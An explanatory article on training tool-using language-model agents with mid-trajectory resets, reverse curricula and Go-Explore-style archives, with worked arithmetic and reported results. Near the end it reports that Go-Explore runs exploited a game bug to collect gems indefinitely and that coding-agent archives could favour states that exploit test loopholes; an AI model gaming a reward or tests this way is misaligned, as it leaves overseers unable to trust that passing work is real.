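# Mid-trajectory resets and reverse curricula for training agents on late-occurring faults

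## Why late faults are rarely practised in training

Mid-trajectory resets are a way of training AI agents that starts practice partway through a task instead of at its first step. These agents are language models that use tools to run commands, read the results and edit files until they judge the task finished. Reverse curricula are one family of these methods, in which training starts near the end of a task and the starting point moves backward as the agent improves. The methods matter because agents now take on tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and ordinary training gives them little practice at handling faults that occur near the end.

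A coding agent might have a task of 60 turns, where a turn is one message from the agent together with its tool calls and their results. By turn 50 it has read the repository, edited a dozen files and installed several packages. It then requests another package, but the package server does not respond. The agent has to work out whether the problem is the network, the package's name or its own settings. It can wait, try a mirror or finish without the package, and a bad choice can waste all its earlier work. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, describes a real run of this kind. An agent trying to set up the Prometheus monitoring software cycled through Go installations, proxy settings, checksum settings and cache locks, and many of its attempts ended in timeouts or failed downloads. About 42% of its environment commands returned errors, and the task failed.

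The server's silence is a *fault*, meaning an error in the environment or in a tool that the agent must handle. It is a *late fault* because it comes after most of the task's turns. A *rollout* is an attempt run to train or test the agent, and a *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt.

At the end of turn 50, the agent faces a *state* with two parts: the environment (files, processes, databases) and the context, meaning the text the agent has in view at that moment. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state at the boundary between turns because midway through a turn the agent has already committed to all of that turn's tool calls, so no context matches the half-changed environment. Both parts have to come from the same moment. If the conversation were restored but the disk were fresh, the agent would read that it had installed packages that are not there.

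A *reset* starts a rollout from a chosen state. If a trainer resets the agent to the end of turn 50 and runs turns 51 to 60, the first 50 turns are the *prefix* and the new turns are the *continuation*. The *start-state distribution* is how often training begins from each state. In ordinary training, every rollout of a task begins from the untouched repository, so the distribution contains a single state. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, still list it among the six components that define a task, along with the states, actions and rewards. A trainer who moves half of the starts to turn 50 has therefore formally changed the task, even though the tests at the end stay the same.

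### One reward for sixty turns

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. For a coding task, the reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it does not. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sparse reward at the end as typical, and names group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and its variants as the default way of learning from it.

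Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and the algorithm gives each attempt an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it turned out than the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and std is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

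Every token the agent writes in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the agent handles 49 turns well and then mishandles the dead server on the 50th, training pushes it away from all 50 turns. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) name this penalty on correct early actions as one of two root causes of poor training on long tasks. The other is that attempts rarely succeed.

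If all eight attempts fail, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation are all 0, so the formula gives 0/0. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, implementations add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, and either way the advantage is zero and the reward does not change the weights. Scoring individual steps by comparing those taken from the same state, or after the same history, does not help with such an *all-fail group*. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that these variants still work from the final reward, which stays zero after discounting. The trainer has still run every attempt, a waste that *Orchard* (2026) stresses for agents, whose attempts are long and tie up a live environment.

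These groups are common even on short problems. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 attempts per question. Every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training, and in about 35% at the end. In coding, *SWE-growth* (2026) reports that 49.4% of groups of four attempts contained both passes and failures, which GRPO needs to learn from a group. Doubling the group size to eight raised the share to only 55.3%.

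In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the consequence for long tasks. One model averaged 83.7 turns per rollout on their software tasks. After ordinary GRPO training, a smaller model solved 8.1% of the training tasks it had initially failed.

### What it costs to reach turn 50

If each turn has a 2% chance of ending the run or damaging it beyond repair, about 36% of attempts (0.98^50) get through turn 50 without either happening.

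Suppose also that a spoiled run stops at once. Turn 1 always takes place, turn 2 takes place with probability 0.98, turn 3 with probability 0.98², and so on, so the average attempt to reach turn 50 lasts (1 − 0.98^50) / 0.02, or about 31.8 turns. Only 36% of attempts get there, so the agent takes an average of 31.8 / 0.364, or about 87 turns, for each encounter with the dead server. If it starts from a restored copy of the state, it needs only the last 10 turns.

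A run still has to reach the state once, but the number of turns saved grows with the number of attempts. Eight attempts at the fault take about 780 turns if each starts from the beginning, but about 170 if all eight continue from the saved state, including the one run needed to reach it.

The reset also changes the mix of passes and failures in each group. If an agent that meets the fault passes the tests one time in five, an agent starting from turn 1 has about a 7% chance of passing, and 55% of its groups of eight fail entirely. With a start from turn 50, only 17% of groups fail entirely. The mixed groups from turn 1 also provide little information about handling the server fault, because about 69% of their failed attempts never reached it. GRPO would mostly be comparing runs that survived the first 50 turns with runs that did not.

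The figure of 87 turns depends on the assumed chance of spoiling a run at each turn. At 1% an arrival takes 65 turns, and at 5% it takes 240. The figure also assumes that spoiled runs stop at once, which they rarely do, because the tests that reveal the failure come at the end. If spoiled runs continue to turn 50, each arrival takes 137 turns. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops some rollouts early by predicting partway through that a group's rewards will all be equal, but this doesn't determine whether a given run can still succeed. Finally, the figure treats all turns as needing the same compute, which makes the reset look somewhat better than it is, since the model has to process a longer context in late turns.

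The least secure assumption is that turns are independent, so that a run that has survived 30 turns has the same 2% chance of failing at turn 31 as it had at turn 1. There is some support for this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time could explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but warned that the evidence was only suggestive. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted curves to success against length for 36 pairings of a model with a task, and a geometric decline, which a constant chance of failure would produce, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, accuracy was near-perfect up to some length and then collapsed. The calculation is useless for agents like these, because they need barely more than 50 turns to reach turn 50 if the collapse comes later, and almost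 never reach it if the collapse comes earlier.

Ord has since revised this view and now thinks that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that curves of success against length cannot show this. Hard tasks drop out early, leaving the easy ones, so the pooled failure rate can appear to fall even if each task's rate is constant. If half of the tasks have a 0.5% chance of failure per turn and the other half 3.5%, the average is still 2%, but each arrival at turn 50 takes an average of 57 turns on the easy tasks and 141 on the hard ones. With equal numbers of attempts, about 82% of all arrivals come from the easy half. Ordinary training would therefore give the agent most of its few late faults on tasks where the rest of the work was already easy for it.

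Zhao also found that the early steps of a long task can be harder than the same steps in a short one. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The task was synthetic, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, so its size may not carry over to coding. But a failure rate measured on 30-turn tasks could well underestimate failures in the first 30 turns of a 60-turn task.

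All of this assumes that the server fails in every run. If it fails in one run out of a hundred, reaching the fault once takes about 8,700 turns on average. Training environments often make such faults rarer still, for defensible reasons. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards rollouts that hit explicit sandbox failures, such as HTTP errors, because the model did not cause them and should not lose reward over them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying some dependency updates in advance so that the agent can concentrate on code. It also warns that training in a clean sandbox can leave an agent weak at recovery, so the KwaiKAT team deliberately introduces missing dependencies and temporary command failures. Adding faults makes them more frequent, but it does not reduce the computation needed to reach turn 50.

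### Where a late state can come from

A trainer who wants to start at turn 50 needs a state to start from, and there are three usual sources.

A *reference trajectory* is a successful attempt by a person or a model, whose intermediate states serve as starting points. *MiRL* (2026) describes R³, a method that starts the learner from intermediate states of correct demonstrations and moves the start backward. Because the learner doesn't need to be able to reach turn 50 itself, reference trajectories are the natural source of starting points for tasks that it always fails. But the files and the conversation at turn 50 are someone else's work, and the learner may never produce anything like them.

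An *archive* holds states from the agent's own earlier attempts. The best-known example is Go-Explore, which returns to archived states and explores from them. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models in two small puzzle environments, storing the intermediate states of successful attempts and starting later rollouts from them. Because the agent changes during training, the method favours recent states so that those reached by earlier, weaker versions do not dominate.

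A *snapshot* saves a state that the current agent has just reached. *SERO* (2026) saves the simulator at every state the agent visits during training, and Liu and colleagues save the disk and the context after every turn. Where no snapshot exists, Hou and colleagues note that a trainer can reset the environment and replay the recorded actions, which takes machine time but doesn't require the model to generate new text. Snapshots suit the current agent best, but the agent must first reach the state to be saved. At a 5% failure rate per turn, more than half of all groups of eight attempts contain none that reaches turn 50, so those groups provide no snapshot from that turn.

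Whichever source supplies the state, the arithmetic shows only that resets let an agent practise late faults in fewer turns, not that late practice is more useful than early practice. An agent that has learned at turn 3 to try a mirror when a download fails may already know what to do at turn 50, in which case the late practice is unnecessary. Resets may also change what the agent learns, because an agent that begins at turn 50 inherits files and a history that it may not have produced, while in use it will have to start from turn 1.

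## Starting near the end and moving the start backward

An agent that trains only from turn 50 gets no practice at turns 1 to 49. A reverse curriculum avoids this by moving the start to an earlier turn each time the agent succeeds often enough, until the agent starts at turn 1.

### Ten choices, last one first

Suppose a task consists of ten consecutive choices, each between two options. One wrong choice ends the attempt, and the agent earns a reward only if it gets all ten right. If it chooses at random from the start, one attempt in 2¹⁰ succeeds, so it needs about 1,024 attempts to earn its first reward. A trainer could instead start the agent at the tenth choice, with the first nine already made correctly. Half of these attempts succeed, so the agent needs about two. The trainer then moves the start back to the ninth choice, which also takes about two attempts because the agent already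 knows the tenth. Learning all ten choices this way takes about 20 attempts.

The gap grows quickly with length. With twenty choices, the agent needs about a million attempts from the start and about 40 in reverse. Attempts from early starts take longer, so it is fairer to count the individual choices the agent makes. By that count, a ten-choice task takes about 2,046 from the start and 65 in reverse, and a twenty-choice task takes about 2.1 million and 230. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports the same pattern for a standard learning algorithm on a toy task of this kind. The number of steps grew exponentially with the length of the chain when every attempt began at the start, and with the square of the length when the start moved backward.

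The reverse order also shifts the agent's practice toward the late turns, which ordinary training neglects. When every attempt starts at the beginning, the agent makes the first choice about 1,024 times before its first reward and the tenth choice only about twice. In the reverse order, it makes the first choice about twice and the tenth about 11 times.

The example assumes that one success is enough to learn a choice, and that the agent starts with no idea which option is right. Language models usually do better than chance. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, consider n steps that each go right with probability p. The first success from the start takes about 1/pⁿ attempts, while learning one step at a time from the end takes about n/p. On a 60-turn task with p = 0.8, that is about 650,000 attempts against 75. But with p = 0.98, the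 agent succeeds from the start about once in 3.4 attempts, while a curriculum that moves back one turn at a time would need 61. The two methods need the same number of attempts when the success rate per turn is about 93%, so a reverse curriculum is worth using only on tasks that the agent almost never completes.

### Random walks outward from the goal

To start near the end, a trainer needs states near the end. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, generated them automatically for simulated robots. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to put a key into a lock, turn it, push it forward and turn it back, with a reward only for reaching the final position. The method needs no demonstration, only one state in which the task is complete. It works as follows:

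1. The list of starts contains one state, the goal itself.
2. The trainer resets the robot to a state picked at random from the list, has it take 50 random actions and adds every state it passes through to the list. After repeating this until the list holds 10,000 states, the trainer draws 200 of them.
3. The trainer adds 100 states from a store of starts that were useful earlier.
4. The robot trains from these 300 states for five updates.
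5. The trainer checks how often the robot succeeded from each start. Starts with a success rate between 10% and 90% go into the store and become the list for the next round, which begins again at step 2.

Florensa and colleagues move the starts a little farther from the goal in each round by having the robot take random actions. They vary the robot's actions because changing its position directly could put the arm inside another object. They also store old starts, which keeps the robot from forgetting what it has already learned.

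The two success limits remove starts from which the robot has little to learn, because it hardly ever receives a reward below 10% and has almost nothing left to improve above 90%. The same limits would suit GRPO, since a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including both passes and failures at a success rate of 10%, and a 99% chance at 50%.

When the robot trained from starts spread evenly over the area, it succeeded in about 2% of attempts at the key task and about 10% at a second task, fitting a ring onto a peg. Nearly all of those successes began with the key or the ring almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from distant starts too. Dropping the success limits slowed learning, but the robot still did better than it had with evenly spread starts, so part of the benefit came from working outward from the goal.

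The method assumes that the trainer can reset the robot to any state, that one goal state is known, and that random actions can lead from the goal to every start that matters and back. Robotic assembly tasks often satisfy the third assumption, since an arm can pull a key out of a lock as well as push it in. Coding tasks do not, because random commands in a finished repository will delete files and break the build but will not produce the half-finished repository of turn 50 or the conversation that led to it.

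### States from a demonstration

A recording of a successful run provides late states to start from, even if the environment isn't reversible. Two groups developed this approach independently in 2018. Salimans and Chen applied it to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded a single demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent began training near the end of this recording. They moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched or beat the score the demonstrator earned from that point on.

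The agent's decisions also depended on its memory of recent play, so Salimans and Chen had to restore that memory as well as the game. Before each attempt, they filled the memory by replaying the part of the demonstration just before the starting point, which they left out of the learning update. Restoring a language-model agent's context serves the same purpose.

The trained agent scored 74,500. It beat the demonstration partly by collecting more diamonds and partly by using a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. An agent that copied the demonstrator's actions could not have found this. But the result comes from one training run, which took two weeks on 128 GPUs, and the same method failed on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

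The agent was also fragile. Its average score fell to 10,000 when Salimans and Chen made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, and to 8,400 when they replaced 1% of its actions with random ones. Human players also lose points under such disturbances, but fewer. This matters for late faults because they also push an agent off the path it has practised, and training from every part of a successful run did not teach this agent to cope with that.

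Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) moved the start backward on a fixed schedule in *Backplay*. In their maze experiments, the agent began up to 4 steps from the end of the demonstration. After 350 rounds of training it began 4 to 8 steps from the end, after 700 rounds 8 to 16 steps, and so on. They found that moving the start too early hurt training, but keeping the agent at one distance longer than necessary did not. Salimans and Chen had also tried a fixed schedule, but found that Montezuma's Revenge needed one that responded to the agent's success.

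Resnick and colleagues also tested whether the order of starts matters by comparing Backplay with starts drawn at random from the whole demonstration. On 100 mazes with optimal demonstrations, Backplay came within five steps of the shortest path in every maze, random starts in 91%, the method of Florensa and colleagues in 51%, and training only from the true start in none. With demonstrations five steps longer than necessary, random starts (98%) did slightly better than Backplay (94%). So in the mazes the agent needed late starts, but not in any particular order. The order was essential in Pommerman, a four-player bombing game that can last 800 steps. When winning brought the only reward, random starts taught the agent almost nothing, while Backplay produced an agent that beat its opponents.

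Backplay can also slow learning. If the demonstrator took a poor route, the agent spends its early training along that route and may take longer to find a better one than an agent that always starts at the beginning would. For a coding agent, a reference trajectory that passes the tests with an awkward design would carry the same risk.

A single schedule for moving the start backward is too fast for some demonstrations and too slow for others. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning* (Tao, Shukla et al., 2024), a method for robot control, therefore gave each demonstration its own schedule. Once the agent could succeed from the beginning of the demonstrations, a forward stage widened training to starting positions the demonstrations did not cover.

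### Revealing part of a written solution

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the state is only text, so the trainer can reset the state by adding the first part of a correct solution to the prompt. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this in their method R³, described in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They cut each worked solution at five or six points, usually line breaks, and had the model finish it from the last cut, then from the one before, and so on back to the question alone.

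The method barely helped when it followed this strict order. Across eight reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.8% with the staged curriculum. Accuracy under the staged curriculum dropped sharply whenever the start moved, which Xi and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting to the simple patterns of the early stages. The final version of R³ mixes all the starting points throughout training and averaged 65.6%, so about two thirds of its improvement over ordinary training came from mixing the starting points.

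Xi and colleagues also removed one group of starting points at a time. Performance dropped most when they removed the starts farthest from the answer, and hardly at all when they removed the nearest ones. The last steps of these short problems were apparently easy enough for the model to learn while practising the earlier ones.

Amani and colleagues criticise R³ as a static way of slicing the data, because it cuts every solution into about the same number of pieces, however hard the problem is, and treats each piece as a separate training example. Their method, AdaBack, adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each problem. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the revealed share, initially 0 and 1, and draws a share at random between them. If the model's average reward on a group of attempts falls below a threshold, that share becomes the new lower limit, so the model gets more help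 next time. If the average reward reaches the threshold, the share becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the trainer reveals 60% of a solution. If two of eight attempts succeed, the next share lies between 60% and 100%. If the trainer draws 80% and five of eight attempts succeed, the following share lies between 0 and 80%. The search continues until the model can solve the problem without help. The trainer occasionally reveals nothing, so that the model also practises under the conditions it will face in use.

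To show that this can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, Amani and colleagues built a harder variant of the ten-choice chain. The model receives 16 random bits, X₁ to X₁₆, and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair, Yᵢ, can be anything. The second, Zᵢ, has to be 1 if an odd number of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and the previous Z are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses gets the whole answer right once in 65,536 attempts on average. Unlike in the ten-choice chain, the right answers differ for every input, so the model has to learn the rule rather than memorise a sequence.

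A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model first learned the answer format from 1,024 solved examples, which were too few for it to learn the rule. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it then never earned more than the 0.1 reward for a correctly formatted answer. With AdaBack, the model at first had to write only the last pair, which it could guess half the time, and it learned the whole task in under 700 training iterations. With R³, its reward was still 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

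On real mathematics problems, the difference between the two curricula is much smaller. With a 1-billion-parameter model, R³ solved 41.5% of the GSM8K test of school arithmetic problems and AdaBack solved 39.2%. On DeepScaleR, a harder collection, AdaBack solved 9.0% and R³ 6.6%. Amani and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions divide cleanly into steps at the line breaks, which suits R³, and that longer chains of reasoning would favour AdaBack. They found no benefit from AdaBack where ordinary reinforcement learning already solved nearly all the training problems, as expected from the arithmetic of p and n. They also cite a test by Havrilla and colleagues (2024) in which moving the start backward through solutions brought negligible gains.

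### Rolling back an agent's turns

For an agent, the trainer has to restore files and processes as well as text. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the 30-billion-parameter agent model ROME, describes a reverse curriculum that does this by executing turns of the reference trajectory in the environment. The model then continues from there. In *Save, Load and Learn*, a later post by the same team, Li, Wang and He (2026) call the method rollback and compare the intermediate states to checkpoints.

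The team found that success on long tasks often depended on a few decisive turns, such as choosing the right tool or reading an important result correctly. Rollback locates these turns by showing where the success rate drops. If the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts from turn 41 but only 20% from turn 40, then turn 40 of the reference contains something the agent cannot yet do reliably. In the strict version, the starting point stays at that turn until the agent has learned it. On one hard training task, ordinary sampling produced only failures, while the agent trained with rollback eventually succeeded from the true start.

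That is a single task, and the team did not keep the strict order for its main training. If the decisive turn comes early, the agent has to work through all the later starting points before reaching it. The team therefore placed starts at several points along the reference and ran them in parallel, which was more efficient on its data. Where none of these starts led to success, the model learned by imitating the reference.

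R³ and ROME both ended up with mixed starts, while Pommerman and the parity task needed ordered starts, or at least a schedule that adapted to each problem. The difference probably comes from how often the agent succeeds without help. If most starting points along a trajectory already produce some successes, mixing them wastes little and avoids sudden jumps in difficulty. If nearly all of them produce only failures, the useful starts lie in a narrow band that moves backward as the agent learns, and even sampling will mostly miss it.

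Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CRPS*, track this band using the agent's own successes. Their method saves successful trajectories and restarts from states near their ends. A controller adjusts the distance to the end so that groups keep producing both passes and failures. The method outperformed ordinary GRPO on two common tests of language-model agents: ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. But the agent must first succeed by chance, because the method can only restart from successful trajectories.

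### Credit for getting closer and credit for finishing

As the start moves back, the attempts grow longer, and the final reward again covers many actions. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting each attempt at a point where the agent is likely to have returned to familiar states.

They define the agent's *capability region* as the set of states from which it completes the task with at least a chosen probability η:

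C = {c : p(c) ≥ η}

Here c is a state and p(c) is the current agent's probability of success from it. A start just outside this region may be 30 turns from the end of the task but only three or four turns from a state that the agent can already handle. The agent then mainly has to learn the few actions that get it into the region, because earlier training has largely covered how to finish from there.

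In the reverse stage, training starts at the last step of a successful reference trajectory. When the agent's estimated success rate from there reaches a threshold η, the start moves back three steps. Du and colleagues set η at 0.6 for ALFWorld and 0.78 for WebShop, much higher than the 20% that Salimans and Chen required. On a 60-turn reference, the start would take 20 moves to reach turn 1. The stage ends when the agent can reliably solve most of the training tasks from their true starts.

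From each start, the agent runs eight short openings of five actions each. Each opening is two actions longer than the distance the start has just moved back, so a good one should end inside the capability region. Each distinct state that the openings reach becomes a branch point, from which the agent runs the task to its end twice. Du and colleagues call the opening the prefix and the rest of the run the suffix, although the agent runs both after the reset.

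The opening and the ending then receive separate advantages. The *left advantage* compares branch points. If V(e) is the share of successful endings from branch point e, every opening that reached e receives

A_left(e) = V(e) − (average V over all eight openings)

The *right advantage* of an ending is its reward minus the average reward of the other endings from the same branch point.

Suppose that an agent has to chill an apple and put it on the counter. Four of its openings take identical actions and end with the apple in front of the fridge, three end with the apple across the room, and one ends with an egg. The endings turn out as follows:

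| State reached | Openings | Rewards of the two endings | V | Left advantage | Right advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, at the fridge | 4 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | +0.31 | 0, 0 |
| Apple, across the room | 3 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.19 | +1, −1 |
| Egg | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.0 | −0.69 | 0, 0 |

The average V over the eight openings is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 8, or about 0.69. The openings that led to the fridge become more likely. From across the room, one ending succeeded, and its actions are reinforced even though the opening before it was worse than average. GRPO would have given both parts of that attempt the same positive advantage. The egg's two failed endings receive no penalty because there is no evidence that a different ending would have worked, so only the opening is penalized.

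Two endings give only a rough estimate of V. From a state where the agent succeeds half the time, the two endings will both succeed or both fail in half of cases, giving an estimate of 1 or 0 when the true value is 0.5. If every ending from every branch point fails, all the advantages are zero, as in any all-fail group. The reverse stage makes this rarer by keeping the start close to states the agent can already solve.

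By the end of the reverse stage, the agent's behaviour has become narrow. On WebShop, the average number of distinct states reached by eight openings fell from 4.1 to 2.2, and in 46% of groups all eight ended in the same state. The agent can complete the task, but mostly by staying near the reference. The forward stage is meant to widen its experience. Every attempt now begins at the true start, so the agent reaches the branch points by itself. The openings are five actions long at first and grow by three actions at a time during training. The average number of distinct states rose to 6.7 early in this stage and later settled at 4.9.

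Du and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method completed. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from states that recur across attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| CRPS | 83.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 74.0 |
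| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | 90.1 | 80.2 | 96.1 | 82.6 |

The lead is large on WebShop and modest on ALFWorld. Du and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the lead. Their method also learned from successful reference trajectories, which GRPO and GiGPO do not use. They tested a single trained model three times with different random seeds, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs.

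Du and colleagues left out parts of the method in an ablation, which gives some idea of where the improvement came from. On WebShop with the smaller model, the reverse stage alone reached 68.8%. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%, using the paired advantages in the reverse stage raised it to 76.6%, and using them in both stages gave the full 80.2%. Every run included the reverse stage, so its own contribution is unknown. The reverse stage alone scored 12 points higher than GRPO, which suggests that it helped considerably, but the GRPO figure comes from another paper. The ablation does show that an agent trained only from states on the reference still had much to gain from practising on states it had reached by itself. PrefixRL and the theory of start-state mismatch also address this difference between reference states and the agent's own.

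### Late practice without faults

All of these curricula teach an agent to complete a task in a working environment. In ALFWorld the fridge always opens, and in WebShop the pages always load. If the coding agent from the 60-turn example trained this way, it would pass through turn 50 in a large share of its attempts, but the package server would respond every time. Its reference trajectories would also come from successful runs, so in most of its late states, little would have gone wrong.

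ROME's training pipeline removes faults, as *ClawGym II* does. *Let It Flow* reports that the team excluded tasks that depend on rate-limited external services. They also discarded rollouts affected by temporary API failures or inconsistent tool responses, because misleading rewards from those rollouts could destabilise training. To train agents on late faults, a trainer would have to add the faults deliberately and reconsider the order of the starts, since a state near the end may no longer be easy.

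## Returning to archived states and continuing from them

A reverse curriculum needs a successful run to work backward from. On an unsolved task, the trainer has only failed attempts, though some may have gone a long way before failing. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) uses this partial progress by saving the states that an agent passes through, whether or not they have led to a reward, and starting later attempts from them.

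### Two ways to lose a promising state

At the time, researchers usually handled games with rare rewards by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that this fails for two reasons, which they called detachment and derailment.

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising state. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting bonuses, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. The rest of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent has used up the bonuses along the path to it, and its neural network has probably forgotten the route.

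*Derailment* means failing to get back to a state that the agent has reached before. These algorithms add random actions to help the agent discover new things, but those actions also disturb its return. If 1% of actions are random and any one of them ruins the attempt, the agent completes a route of 300 precise actions only about 5% of the time. The 60-turn coding agent has a similar problem reaching turn 50, but the cause is its own mistakes.

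### Cells and the archive

An Atari game has too many screens to store them all, so Go-Explore groups similar states into *cells*. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and screens that look identical after shrinking share a cell. A version that uses more knowledge of the game defines a cell by the room, the level, the character's position and the keys the character holds.

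The archive begins with a single cell, the start of the game. It grows as the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell at random, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new cells.
2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
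4. It adds every new cell to the archive, along with the saved game, the score and the actions that led there. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.

The archive prevents detachment, and loading a saved game prevents derailment because nothing random happens on the way back. The program could also return by replaying the stored actions, but loading the game cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. This phase uses no neural network.

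If the cells are too small, the archive fills up with nearly identical screens, and if they are too large, the program misses real progress. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) therefore had the program adjust how much it shrank the screens during the search.

### From one lucky route to a reliable player

The search produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase, *robustification*, trains a neural network to play well under randomness. To train it, Ecoffet and colleagues used the backward method of Salimans and Chen, with routes from the archive in place of a human demonstration. They added random delays at the start of the game and random repeats of the player's actions. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one route and in all five attempts with ten. The archive can thus supply the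 successful trajectories that a reverse curriculum needs.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the 2020 version averaged 43,791 points without knowledge of the game, compared with 11,618 for the best previous method. When it used game knowledge to define cells by position, room, level and keys, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions, it averaged 6,954 without game knowledge and 102,571 with it.

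The comparison favours Go-Explore in one respect, because most of the earlier methods could not reload a saved game and had to cope with randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that many applications train in a simulator, and that only the finished agent has to cope with randomness. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent, because its trainer controls the sandbox.

The search also found a bug that let the character stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. In the 2019 experiments, 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level exploited it in their best route, and Ecoffet and colleagues had to remove those routes before training. An archive for coding agents could similarly fill up with states that look promising only because of a loophole in the tests.

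Another version trains a network to return to a given cell by following the stored route one cell at a time, instead of reloading the game. The network has to handle randomness from the beginning, so this version needs no robustification. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, well above earlier methods but far below the version that reloads the game. The network also explored better than random actions, eventually discovering over four times as many new cells. For the coding agent, however, returning this way would mean repeating the first 50 turns.

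### Choosing where to return without cells

Coding tasks have no obvious equivalent of a shrunken screen. Liu and colleagues looked for reusable checkpoints for 248 trajectories on tasks that an agent had at first failed. Requiring an identical history of messages and tool calls produced a match for only two trajectories (0.8%), since details such as timestamps and process numbers differ between runs. Comparing every file in the workspace instead produced a match for 91 (36.7%). Even with the same files, two agents may have read different things and have different plans.

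If almost every state is unique, visit counts give little help in choosing which one to return to. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead prompts GPT-4 with the list of archived states to pick the most promising one, choose actions from there and decide which new states to keep. This method solved all 100 problems in a set of arithmetic puzzles, about 71% faster than a systematic search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) ranks archived states by reward and adds a bonus for those it has seldom explored from. That works if every state has its own reward, but a coding task usually has only one reward, at the end.

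In mathematics, *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) restarts from the points in a solution where the model was least certain of its next word. Across eight benchmarks, its method (FR3E) scored on average 1.8 to 3.1 points higher than an improved form of GRPO, depending on the model. *MARGE* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) continues from every intermediate step of a solution the model wrote itself, which removes the need to choose restart points. It uses a correct solution for problems the model usually fails and an incorrect one for problems it usually solves, so that more groups contain both passes and failures.

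Restarting from a poorly chosen archived state can work worse than starting over. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared the two approaches on five command-line tasks, with five runs per task and a million tokens per run. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of the 25 runs, while a Go-Explore-style archive succeeded in 6. Graviet works at Daytona, the company whose sandboxes the study used, so a commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

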